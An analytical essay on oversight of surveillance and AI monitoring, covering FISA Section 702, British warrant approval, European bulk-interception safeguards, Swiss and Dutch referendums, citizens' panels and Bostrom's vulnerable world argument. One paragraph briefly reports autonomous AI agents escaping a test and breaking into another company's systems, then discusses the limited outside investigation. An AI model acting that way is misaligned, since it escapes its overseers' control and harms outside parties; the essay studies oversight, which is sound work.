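Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court authorisations run until their own expiry dates. The court reportedly approved another year of collection in March, so it can continue until 17 March 2027. Officials want the law restored. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) cites the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That figure shows how much the agencies use the data, but not how much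 they would lose if they needed a warrant to search it for information about Americans.

Supporters hope to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, which may also carry the chip-tracking rules. More than 25 civil-society groups object that this would avoid a proper debate, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net community, 2026). By 18 November Congress had not decided whether to include it. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support collapsed after Trump picked a loyalist, Bill Pulte, to lead the intelligence office temporarily, though leading Democrats now back renewal. The law had not changed when Pulte arrived, so the Democrats who withdrew their support had apparently been trusting the people in charge more than the safeguards.

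### Britain's minister and judge

Until the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, British ministers approved interception warrants on their own. Under the Act, a minister decides whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. In urgent cases the warrant can take effect first, and the commissioner reviews it within three working days. This "double lock" also covers notices like the secret one to Apple. The minister answers to Parliament for the policy, at least in theory, and the commissioner can refuse approval without having to worry about re-election.

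The commissioners refuse few warrants, and they depend on what the agencies tell them. That dependence caused a serious failure at MI5, the domestic intelligence agency. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 had held some people's data unlawfully between 2014 and 2019 because it lacked proper controls on storage and deletion. MI5 had known about the problem for years without properly informing the ministers and judges who approved its warrants. Much of the detail became public because the campaign group Liberty took the government to court.

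The same commissioner's office inspects agencies and police forces and publishes an annual report that describes serious errors. Some are simple mistakes in tracing internet addresses, such as a wrong digit or time zone, which can send police to an innocent person's home. In 2011, before the Act, police arrested Nigel Lang of Sheffield on suspicion of possessing child abuse images because someone had typed an extra digit. He later received £60,000 in compensation. Since 2016, the commissioner has had to tell victims about such errors, but only if the error caused significant harm and telling them is in the public interest. People who suspect surveillance can complain to the tribunal without proof, an easier route than the US Supreme Court left to Americans in 2013. But the tribunal, founded in 2000, did not rule against an intelligence agency until 2015.

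British reviewers have also tested whether surveillance works. In 2016 the lawyer David Anderson examined about 60 secret case studies with a small team that included a technical expert. He found that the agencies had proved their need for bulk interception, which means collecting communications in large quantities and searching them later. The American board had reached the opposite conclusion about phone records, so a reviewer with full access can evidently find for or against the agencies.

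### The European safeguards as a checklist

Snowden's documents also revealed British bulk interception, and campaigners challenged it at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court's Grand Chamber held that states may intercept in bulk, but only with safeguards at every stage. The older British system failed because a minister authorised interception without independent approval, applications did not list the categories of search terms, and staff could search for a named person without prior internal approval.

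The court reasoned that intrusion grows as a message moves from automatic collection to a search, then to an analyst, and finally into a report. Chat review has much the same steps, as a prompt moves from storage to a classifier, then to a human reviewer, and finally to the police. The table applies the court's eight points to a chatbot company and American chip controls. The judgment binds European governments, so neither is legally required to meet all eight.

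| What the rules must cover | Company logging AI chats | US monitoring of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for monitoring | In its own policies, which it can change | In published export rules |
| Whose data it may examine | Everyone's by software; vague criteria for human review | Companies above published thresholds |
| Authorisation | No outside approval | No outside approval; the Commerce Department decides |
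| Selection and use of data | Mostly internal rules | Few published limits on use inside government |
| Sharing with others | Own criteria for police referrals, within privacy law | Confidentiality rules, with exceptions |
| Duration and deletion | Published by some companies, with gaps | Exporters keep records five years; no clear public deadline for official copies |
| Independent supervision | Privacy regulators in Europe and Canada; no dedicated US body | Congress and an inspector general, but no specialist body |
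| Independent review afterwards | Complaints and lawsuits, if users find out | Very limited access to courts |

The companies most obviously lack independent authorisation. An outside body could approve the categories a classifier searches for and the threshold for calling the police, though a judge could not sensibly approve every automatic scan. After monitoring has taken place, European users have more protection than users in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law. EU law lets users demand a copy of their data and complain to a regulator that can order deletion and fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

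Chip monitoring has clearer public rules than chat logging but weaker legal remedies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult the public and from most court challenges. A company that is refused a licence generally appeals within the Commerce Department. These limits matter less while officials collect only addresses and amounts of compute. If officials began to inspect training data, the law would leave companies and the people described in the data with little protection.

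### Oversight and public acceptance

Mentioning court approval raised support by 12 points in Pew's 2013 wording experiment. Few other experiments seem to have varied judicial approval on its own, so the evidence for this effect depends heavily on that result. In another Pew survey the same month, 56 per cent of Americans said the federal courts were failing to set adequate limits on the collection of phone and internet data, and 30 per cent said the limits were adequate. People may value court approval in principle and still doubt that the existing courts provide enough oversight.

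In a British survey that the Alan Turing Institute published in 2025, about six in ten people said they understood the work of the national security agencies only slightly or not at all. Presumably even fewer have heard of the commissioner who inspects those agencies. This would help explain why trust in supervision had no clear effect of its own in the Dutch experiment.

An overseer that few people have heard of may matter more after a scandal, when people want to know what happened and no longer believe the agency. No one seems to have tested this. Researchers could show people a report of an abuse, tell half of them that an inspector had found it and the other half that a leaker had, and ask both groups whether they support the monitoring, then ask again a month later. Regular reports of errors might well lower support at first, as the expert warning about weak security did in Ziller and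 Helbling's experiment. An overseer should publish them anyway, because legitimacy can last only if people still accept the monitoring when they know its drawbacks.

### Restraint or cover

From 1979 to 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. Critics conclude that the court approves whatever the government wants and makes the surveillance look lawful. Its defenders say that officials drop or fix weak requests before the court has to refuse them.

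The 2025 figures support both readings, depending on what is counted. Of the government's final applications, 250 asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified eight. But the government must first submit a draft, and court administrators count those too. Of 257 proposed applications, the court granted 157 unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely. It therefore changed or refused

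(82 + 15 + 3) ÷ 257 ≈ 39 per cent.

This is good evidence that the judges read the applications. It doesn't show whether they made important changes or only corrected details, or how they treat large programmes, where one approval can cover hundreds of thousands of people.

The phone-records case is the strongest evidence for the critics. When the story broke, President Obama reassured the public that Congress had authorised the programme and federal judges were supervising it. Both statements were true, but they made a programme that later failed in court sound safer than it was. The case also supports the defenders, because an official board with access to classified information showed how little the programme had achieved and Congress then changed the law, although it took a leak to start that process.

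The American court seems to have been better at enforcing the details of a programme than at asking whether it should exist, probably in large part because it heard only one side. An overseer of AI monitoring could have the same weakness if a company or ministry supplied all its information, and it would need somebody whose job is to argue for the people being monitored.

### Who could oversee AI monitoring

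Data protection authorities already have a legal right to investigate companies that log chats, and in Europe they can enter offices and demand records. They are independent of the companies and usually of ministers, but they are slow. The Canadian investigation of OpenAI reported in 2026 on models from 2023, and OpenAI is contesting the British Columbia commissioner's order for documents. These authorities would need engineers who can test a classifier and a right to choose for themselves which cases to sample.

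Random sampling would help inspectors estimate how often a classifier flags harmless users, but it would be almost useless for finding threats the classifier missed. An inspector who checked 1,000 randomly chosen flagged accounts could estimate the share of harmless users among them to within about three percentage points. In the earlier example of a billion users, however, the classifier missed 10 dangerous people among some 999 million it did not flag. An inspector who intruded on 100,000 of those users by reading their chats would have about a one in 1,000 chance of finding even one dangerous person. It would be better to test the classifier with invented conversations.

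Chip records contain little personal data, so compute monitoring needs a different overseer. AI regulators know more about models and hardware. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers and test their general-purpose models. But a regulator that relies on monitoring to find dangerous projects has a reason to want more of it, as the Commerce Department does with chips. A separate body should therefore review the regulator's demands. It should have access to the requests and the data received, and its staff should be able to tell whether a usage record would have been enough.

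Private auditors could provide expertise that governments lack. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine a company's models, security and decisions, using confidential records and staff interviews. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best current practice, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The top two are not yet feasible. To protect auditors' independence, they want public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies, and a non-profit body that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. They also want alternatives to having the audited company pay, because auditors have a reason not to offend a company that pays them.

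After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that the investigators were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. California's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because the law covers only narrowly defined incidents.

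Goyal and colleagues simulated audits with different amounts of data, computing power and access to a model's internal workings. Data and computing power helped more than deeper access when the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting a developer who passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another. By analogy, an auditor could probably measure a chat classifier's false flags with a good sample of cases, but would need deeper access to confirm that the company had supplied the classifier it actually uses. The models in these two tests were tiny, so the results are only a rough guide to commercial systems.

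International inspectors would be the natural choice if rival states agreed to limit AI training. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, offers a partial model. AI inspectors would need access to data centres at short notice, chip and security specialists from several countries, including rivals, and funding that no single state could cut off. They would also have to protect trade secrets, perhaps with confidential computing. Even under a strong treaty, they would depend on the host government's cooperation. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009. An expulsion would at least warn other states that something might be wrong, whereas a chatbot company can now refuse an outside auditor without the public hearing about it.

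## Referendums and citizens' panels on monitoring

Courts and inspectors check surveillance on the public's behalf but rarely ask what the public wants. Switzerland and the Netherlands have held votes on surveillance and identity laws. Elsewhere, researchers and regulators have brought together small panels of ordinary people to study such questions for days or weeks. The table shows four national votes. Its fourth column estimates how many eligible voters backed the winning side, since about half did not vote.

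| Vote | Turnout | Result | Winning side's share of eligible voters | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland 2016: intelligence powers | 42.6% | 65.5% for | 28% | Law took effect in 2017 |
| Netherlands 2018: intelligence powers (advisory) | 51.5% | 49.4% against, 46.5% for, 4.0% blank | 25% | Government kept the law but amended it |
| Switzerland 2021: privately issued electronic ID | 51% | 64% against | 33% | Government designed a new version |
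| Switzerland 2025: state-issued electronic ID | 49.6% | 50.4% for | 25% | Government added safeguards and delayed the launch |

### Two votes on intelligence powers

The Swiss law of 2016 let the intelligence service tap phones, search emails and hide cameras and microphones, according to DW's *Swiss vote for more government surveillance* (2016). The defence minister, the cabinet and the Federal Administrative Court all had to approve each case, and the government expected about ten cases a year, Swissinfo reported. These limits probably reassured voters, who were probably also frightened by terrorist attacks in Paris, Brussels and Nice during the previous year.

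The law reached well beyond ten cases a year, because it also let the service search internet traffic that crossed the Swiss border by cable, which could include anyone's messages. In November 2025 the Federal Administrative Court held that these searches lacked adequate safeguards and gave lawmakers five years to fix the problem. The majority of almost two to one was good evidence that the public accepted the law, but it did not make up for the missing safeguards.

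The Dutch law also allowed bulk interception of cable traffic, and its opponents called it the "dragnet law". Students in Amsterdam started a petition that forced an advisory referendum on 21 March 2018. Municipal elections were the same day, which probably explains much of the turnout, since only 32 per cent had voted in the previous referendum. It may also explain why 4 per cent left the question blank. Among those who chose a side, 51.5 per cent opposed the law. The record of the Dutch electoral council, Kiesraad (2018), includes a voter's objection that blank votes should count too, which would leave neither side with a majority.

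The Dutch government put the law into effect that May but promised changes. The services would have to make their interception as targeted as possible and seek yearly approval to keep the cable data they had collected. Parliament wrote such limits into law in 2021. In 2024 a temporary law loosened some of the advance checks for investigations of states that carry out cyberattacks. Voters could not call a referendum on that law, because the Senate had voted 40 to 35 in July 2018 to abolish advisory referendums (Eerste Kamer, *Stemming Intrekking Wet raadgevend referendum*, 2018). The 2018 referendum improved the original law but gave the public no lasting control over it.

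### The two Swiss votes on electronic identity

An electronic identity, or e-ID, lets people prove their identity or age online. In March 2021, Swiss voters rejected a law under which private companies would have issued e-IDs. Heise's *Switzerland* lists financial companies, health insurers and state-affiliated organisations among the expected providers. The Swiss federal government's summary, *e-ID Act*, gives private control as the main reason for the defeat. Voters also worried about their personal data, according to Swissinfo's *Five lessons from Swiss voters' acceptance of e-ID*.

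Under the new law, only the state issues the e-ID, which is free and voluntary. The data stay on the user's phone, and a business should receive only what it needs. Someone buying wine, for example, can prove they are old enough without revealing their date of birth. Parliament passed the law by a large majority in 2024, but opponents, including the Pirate Party and the youth wing of the right-wing Swiss People's Party, collected enough signatures to force a vote.

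A poll published on 17 September 2025 found 59 per cent in favour of Switzerland's e-ID law and 38 per cent against, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today*. Eleven days later, the law passed with 50.39 per cent of the vote, as the Swiss federal government's *e-ID law approved at the ballot box* (2025) reports. Only eight of the 26 cantons had a majority in favour. The law won by about 21,000 votes, and the margin would have been smaller without Swiss citizens living abroad. *Switzerland to introduce e-ID* (Rutz, 2025) reports that 64 per cent of voters abroad supported the law, compared with 50.14 per cent of other voters.

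### Why support rose

Support rose by about 15 percentage points in four and a half years. The official post-vote survey, gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse September 2025* (2025), partly supports the obvious explanation, which is state control. Of the voters surveyed, 76 per cent agreed that a state solution was preferable to depending on technology companies. But 67 per cent of those who had voted no also agreed, so removing the private companies had not been enough to win them over. When asked for their own reasons, opponents most often mentioned poor data protection.

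The redesign also changed where the data were stored and how much a business could see, and nobody can tell from the result how much each change mattered. The Social Democrats and Greens, who had opposed the 2021 law, supported the new one, and more than two-thirds of their sympathisers voted yes in 2025. The parties may have switched because of the redesign, since both had objected to private control. Four more years of using digital services, including COVID certificates, could also have made some people more comfortable with an e-ID and others more suspicious of it.

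Swissinfo argues that an unrelated question on the same ballot nearly caused the law to fail. Voters were also deciding whether to abolish a tax on the notional rent of owner-occupied homes, which drew conservative rural homeowners to the polls. According to gfs.bern, 64 per cent of homeowners voted, compared with 39 per cent of tenants, an unusually large gap. If Swissinfo is right, the redesign won over more people than the result suggests. But homeowners tend to be both older and richer, and support for the e-ID was lower among older voters and higher among richer ones. Only 40 per cent of voters aged 70 and over supported it, compared with 69 per cent of those with household incomes above 11,000 francs a month.

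The property tax also dominated the campaign. Campaigners declared 8.54 million francs for the two questions, of which only 1.44 million went on the e-ID, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Transparency in political funding* (2025). fög's *Abstimmungsmonitor* (2025) found that the e-ID had received less media attention than in 2021. Voters may have been less informed as a result, though 64 per cent told gfs.bern that they had known from the start how they would vote.

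Among voters with very high trust in the federal data protection commissioner, 79 per cent voted yes, compared with 16 per cent of those with little trust. People who trust the commissioner probably also trust the government and technology more, so this gap doesn't show that trust in the commissioner won votes by itself.

A quarter of yes voters agreed that a state-run e-ID carried risks of misuse and surveillance. They had evidently weighed at least one drawback and accepted it, so their support is stronger evidence of consent than a favourable answer to a poll that mentions only benefits.

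### What the government did with a narrow win

A month after the vote, the Swiss Federal Chancellery called the result worrying in its slides *Nach der Abstimmung, was jetzt?* (2025) and asked how such a wide gap could open between politicians and the public. Beat Jans, the minister responsible, had told officials to address the opponents' main criticisms before the e-ID launched. Under the changes described in the Swiss federal government's *Strengthening acceptance of e-ID with additional measures* (2026), businesses must list in a public register what data they want and why. If a business requests data it hasn't listed, the app warns the user, who can report the request, and the government can exclude the business from the system.

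Each person will also receive several technically different e-IDs and present each one only once, so businesses can't use them to link a customer's visits. This achieves part of what David Chaum's anonymous credentials offer. But the issuer could still recognise the e-IDs if it kept a record of them and compared it with the businesses' data.

Opponents asked the Federal Supreme Court to annul the vote, partly because Swisscom, the state-owned telephone company, had given 30,000 francs to a committee campaigning for the law. In April 2026 the court ruled that the complaints about this donation had come too late, according to Bundesgericht's *Beschwerden verspätet* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss Supreme Court refuses to annul e-ID vote* reports that two judges nevertheless strongly criticised Swisscom. The donation was only about 2 per cent of the declared campaign money, but a state company's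 support for one side gives the losers a reason to distrust such a close result.

The government had planned to launch the e-ID on 1 December 2026. In June it postponed the launch to add security measures in response to advances in AI, according to *Die E-ID kommt später als geplant* (Netzwoche, 2026), which says no new date has been set. *Einführung der E-ID verzögert sich* (Hubacher, 2026) gives the first half of 2027. Until people use the e-ID, nobody can know whether they would still support it after a leak.

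### How citizens' panels work

Citizens' panels let people propose changes to a law rather than just accept or reject it, as in a referendum. Organisers typically invite thousands of randomly chosen households, then draw a group from the volunteers that resembles the population in age, sex, education and other respects. Members receive a briefing and question experts who disagree with each other. They then discuss the subject in small groups, with a facilitator who makes sure everyone is heard, and agree on recommendations.

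The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, set up its Citizens' Biometrics Council in 2020 to consider technologies such as face and voice recognition. The institute's *Countermeasures* (2022) describes 50 members who spent more than 60 hours in workshops over eight months. The institute recruited them for their varied backgrounds and views, and deliberately included more people from groups that biometrics might harm. The members themselves decided to ask where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable uses of biometrics.

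The council made 30 recommendations, which mostly set conditions for using biometrics. Members wanted more comprehensive laws, a strong independent body to oversee the technology, and minimum standards for its design and use. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, considered these recommendations when it drafted guidance for organisations that use biometrics. In November 2022 the ICO asked 30 of the members whether the draft met their concerns.

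The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) reports that panel members were pleased with the guidance on bias, consent and transparency but doubted the regulator could enforce it. Of the 29 who answered, 25 said binding rules mattered more than guidance. Some suggested a public register of where organisations use biometrics, similar to the register of data requests that Switzerland later planned for its e-ID.

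The council wanted a new law, which the regulator could not give it. The British government, which had the power to legislate, had meanwhile proposed to abolish the office of the commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras and divide its work among other regulators. The council therefore had much less influence on the government than on the regulator, which was already willing to listen.

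### Panels on health data and AI

In 2021 three citizens' juries, with 18 members each, considered how the English health service had shared patients' data during the pandemic. Of the schemes they examined, they supported OpenSAFELY most. It lets researchers run programs on patients' records but gives them only summary results, and a public log shows every program they run. The jurors liked its openness and security, and most wanted an independent body that included lay people to decide on future uses. The government kept OpenSAFELY and in 2025 opened it to research on other diseases. It might have done so for the system's scientific results alone, so it is hard to say how much the juries contributed.

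The technology company Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab have held larger forums on AI. In one, which Meta reported in 2025, people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents that remember earlier conversations. They supported this memory if the company was open about it and users had control. Such memory is a kind of conversation logging, but its purpose is to help the user. People might set stricter conditions if the company also searched the conversations for threats. User control would be hard to offer in that case, because a dangerous user would switch the search off.

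### Objections and replies

Most voters have little time to study surveillance law, which matters less when a law is easy to understand. In the gfs.bern survey, 81 per cent of voters said the e-ID law was fairly easy to understand, though people can overestimate how well they understand a law. A law on scanning chats would be harder, because voters would need to know how often the software flags harmless people. A panel can help. In Oregon, starting in 2010, panels of about 20 voters studied a proposed law for several days, and the state printed their statement in the pamphlet it sent to every voter.

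Panels are too small to measure public opinion. If 60 per cent of a randomly chosen panel of 50 supported a measure, support in the population could plausibly be from 46 to 74 per cent. Deliberation also changes people's views, so members are no longer typical of a public that has not deliberated. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that small panels cannot be statistically representative and uses them to gather a wide range of views. Panels are therefore better at finding the conditions a monitoring law should meet than at showing that the public accepts it. Whoever pays for a panel can also influence its conclusions by choosing the topic and the experts. This is a reason to let members choose their own question, as the biometrics council did.

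A majority can also approve monitoring that falls mainly on a minority. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2019 survey of 4,109 British adults, half of white respondents would let police use facial recognition day to day with suitable safeguards, compared with 34 per cent of Black, Asian and other minority ethnic respondents. Those who vote may also be unrepresentative of the population. Turnout in the Swiss e-ID vote was 32 per cent among people with household incomes below 3,000 francs a month, who mostly opposed the law, and 61 per cent among those with incomes above 11,000.

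Locke replied that people who join a political society agree to be bound by its majority. Simmons would answer that most people never joined one in any sense that counts as consent. A more practical reply is to require less support for measures that people can refuse. A narrow majority seems enough for an optional e-ID. Compulsory monitoring needs wider support and a court that can protect the minority. The British government retreated from compulsory digital ID after a petition and a fall in the polls, without any vote. Even an optional scheme can become hard to refuse. Swissinfo notes that the word "optional" does not appear in the Swiss law, and that almost a third of the population would struggle with an e-ID or refuse to use one.

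Governments can fairly say that they can't debate secret operations in public. The Swiss and Dutch votes avoided this problem by asking voters about legal powers and leaving the choice of targets to officials. AI companies could similarly keep their classifiers' exact rules secret while publishing error rates and the number of police referrals. Voters would also need to know about the broadest power in the law, which in Switzerland was the search of cable traffic rather than the surveillance involved in the ten cases a year.

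Foreigners usually have no vote, even on monitoring that affects them. About a quarter of Switzerland's residents are not citizens, and they could not vote on the e-ID, although it is also meant for those with a residence permit. In the Netherlands, a German living in Amsterdam could vote in the city council election held on the same day as the referendum on the intelligence law, but not in the referendum. The problem is greater for a chatbot with users in almost every country, because a vote in the United States would exclude most of them. A panel can include foreign residents and users abroad, as Meta's forum did, but Meta was free to ignore what they said.

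## Whether catastrophic risk can justify monitoring without consent

Swiss voters who lost the e-ID referendum can at least decline to use the e-ID. A scheme meant to prevent a catastrophe could not offer that choice, because the people it most needed to watch would be the first to decline. Its supporters therefore have to show that the danger justifies monitoring people who refuse. Their argument has four premises:

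1. Some uses of AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Monitoring would substantially lower that risk.
3. No less intrusive measure would lower it as much.
4. The power to monitor would not create a comparable danger.

Some people argue that catastrophic risk justifies monitoring even those who refuse it. Their conclusion depends partly on the moral assumption that preventing a great harm to others can override a person's refusal. Most people accept this assumption in the case of quarantine.

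### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Physicists might have drawn one in the 1930s if a nuclear bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but someone would have rediscovered the method, and a few people would have used it.

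Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless governments get far better at stopping individuals from causing it or at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to illustrate what it might take to stop every individual from causing a catastrophe. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Watching the whole world would cost $140 per person a year, or more than a trillion dollars in total, which Bostrom puts at under 1 per cent of world output.

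Bostrom does not recommend building this surveillance system. The paper calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question" and treats it as only a pro tanto reason for more surveillance, one that other considerations may outweigh. It "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, and warns that a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay, accepts that Bostrom's claim is this limited but still rejects it.

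The argument supports only a capacity to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. Yet Bostrom also suggests that the tags might pay for themselves by reducing ordinary crime, a use that would be function creep from the start. The argument does not settle who has the right to run such a system. Bostrom says the hypothesis does not rule out one superpower imposing it on everybody else, or require that superpower to use "only fully legitimate means".

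### Uncertain probabilities

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk depend on judgement because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, held before the release of ChatGPT, the median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave about 2 per cent. These forecasts include accidents and systems that escape control, which monitoring users would do little to prevent.

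Uncertainty is a poor reason to ignore a danger, though it may seem wrong to override people's refusal because of a risk estimate that informed forecasters dispute by a factor of six. Even a 2 per cent risk is far more than regulators would tolerate from a nuclear plant.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* raises another objection, that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, but the figure is a guess, and most of them presumably lack the skill. Researchers can test whether AI would give them that skill by comparing how far novices get with and without a model's help. Such tests are a better basis for monitoring than a general forecast of catastrophe.

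A grave danger can't be enough by itself to justify monitoring without consent, because there are many grave dangers, and little privacy would survive if each one overrode it without further tests. *Climate change and state interference*, for example, argues that where fighting climate change conflicts with protecting privacy, there is good reason to fight it.

### Attackers who leave for unmonitored models

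Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where no provider receives the prompts. An attacker who expects monitoring can switch to one, while most harmless users keep using monitored models. Supporters of monitoring reply, fairly, that many criminals are careless and that open models usually trail the best commercial ones. But the lag only delays the problem, since open models will probably later gain an ability that only commercial models have this year.

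Stopping some attackers may also reduce the risk less than it seems. Suppose ten people want to release a pathogen, and each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6 per cent.

Monitoring that stopped half of them would lower this to 4.9 per cent. With 1,000 such people, the chance would be above 99.9 per cent, and stopping half would still leave it above 99 per cent. Partial monitoring is therefore useful while capable attackers are rare, but nearly useless in the world Bostrom fears, where they are common. Bostrom similarly suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers by changing people's motives might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

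This is why the Panopticon has to cover everyone. Its cameras would see whatever people typed, so neither encryption nor an open model would hide anything. A government could move in that direction by banning open models or putting scanners on people's own computers. Each such step would strengthen supporters' claim that monitoring works, but it would also make the monitoring more intrusive and more dangerous in the wrong hands. That would weaken their claims that nothing milder would do and that abuse is a lesser danger.

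### Narrower measures

An attacker has to make a pathogen as well as design it. Bostrom therefore suggests that synthetic DNA could come from a few closely monitored companies rather than from machines that anyone can buy. Laboratories could vet their staff, and suppliers could check their customers. Better air filtration would protect people from both engineered and natural diseases without monitoring anyone.

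Inspectors could test an AI model before its release, and developers could remove dangerous material from its training data. This would put the burden on a small number of companies instead of a billion users. It would also cover open-weight models, provided inspectors tested them before the developer published them.

Bostrom replies that targeted measures protect against "only special subsets of scenarios", so a danger nobody had foreseen would get past them. It would probably get past a chat classifier too, because someone has to specify what the classifier should detect. Stored conversations would be more useful, since investigators could search them once they understood the danger, but Bostrom describes cases where they would have only hours or days to act.

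The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, would rather reduce the surprise by mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that governments could identify dangerous branches early and steer research away from them. Such a map would be hard to draw and might help an attacker, but making it would not require watching the public. For a danger that experts already know about, such as engineered pathogens, supporters of monitoring every user need to show how much it would add to laboratory inspections and DNA controls.

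### Abuse by a state or a company

In *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy* (2022), the philosopher Peter Königs warns that a democracy may decay and leave its surveillance system to a government that uses it to enforce illegitimate laws. The stored data could make the takeover easier, because an aspiring dictator would already know who the opposition was.

Ćirković adds that repression may create the people that monitoring is meant to stop. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, but persecution plausibly makes some people want revenge.

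Bostrom suggests dividing control of the system so that several independent bodies must agree before it can operate and each decision-maker sees only the information they need. Designing the system carefully in calm times might also prevent a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis. This concern is reasonable, since Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, but it is a better reason to write the safeguards early than to start collecting data early.

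Bostrom objects to waiting for a warning because a surveillance system takes years to build, perhaps longer than the warning would allow. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. But a later government could keep the system and dismantle its safeguards. In early 2025, the White House took only weeks to leave the American privacy oversight board without a quorum.

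A company can't imprison anyone, but it can rewrite its own rules overnight or be sold to a new owner. Its managers could search its users' logs for journalists who are investigating them, or for employees of a rival. A law that made companies monitor their users would add the danger of abuse by the state, because companies and the state would each gain access to information through the other.

### A break-even calculation

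Monitoring is worth its costs only if

*r* × *H* > *a* × *D* + *C*

where *r* is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, *H* is the harm it would do, *a* is the added probability of serious abuse, *D* is the harm of that abuse, and *C* is the everyday cost. Everyday costs include money, false accusations and people who avoid asking for help.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is 1 per cent, and it would kill 100 million people. Suppose monitoring would cut that risk by a fifth. The reduction, *r*, is then 0.2 percentage points, and the expected benefit is 0.002 × 100 million = 200,000 lives. Suppose also that serious abuse of monitoring means a lasting dictatorship, as bad as 20 million deaths, and that the everyday harms of monitoring are as bad as 20,000 deaths.

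| Risk of catastrophe removed | Added risk of abuse | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 200,000 | 120,000 | Yes |
| 0.2 points | 1 point | 200,000 | 220,000 | No |
| 0.05 points | 0.5 points | 50,000 | 120,000 | No |
| 0.05 points | 0.1 points | 50,000 | 40,000 | Yes |

Monitoring that removes 0.2 points of risk is no longer justified once it adds more than 0.9 points of risk from abuse. Nobody can estimate the chance of a future dictatorship precisely enough to tell 0.5 points from 1. An agency that wants the power to monitor has an interest in choosing the lower figure, so somebody else should make the estimate.

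In the rows where monitoring removes only 0.05 points, most attackers may have moved to open models, or laboratory inspections may have already removed most of the risk. The calculation should count only what monitoring adds to the best narrower measures, because comparing it with doing nothing will overstate its value.

Making the catastrophe larger does not settle the matter either. If AI could cause human extinction, *H* might include everyone who would otherwise have lived, and almost any reduction in risk would seem to justify any sacrifice. But a permanent world dictatorship would also harm all those future people, so *D* would become enormous too. *A Modern Pascal's Wager for Mass Electronic Surveillance* (Danks 2014) identifies a deeper obstacle. One side of the debate argues about rights and the other about consequences, so no calculation of consequences alone can resolve their disagreement.

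### Power that nobody uses

The calculation counts abuse only as something that might happen. Republican philosophers, whose tradition goes back to ancient Rome, object to the unchecked power itself. Philip Pettit writes in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that a person is dominated in a choice if someone else has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. If an employer could fire a worker for talking about politics but chooses not to, the worker can speak only with the employer's permission and so is not free in the republican sense.

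*Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* (Schneier, 2016) describes a lecture in which Nissenbaum applied Pettit's idea to large-scale data collection. On this account, the collection is wrong because it gives the collector the power to curtail people's freedom, even if the collector never uses that power. The historian Quentin Skinner took the same view of state surveillance in an interview with Richard Marshall, and said that a promise to use the power only for the common good does not help. *Surveillance Capitalism or Information Republic?* (2022) uses republican theory to analyse domination by companies. A chatbot company that stores conversations and decides for itself whom to ban or report would seem to dominate its users, however kindly it treats them.

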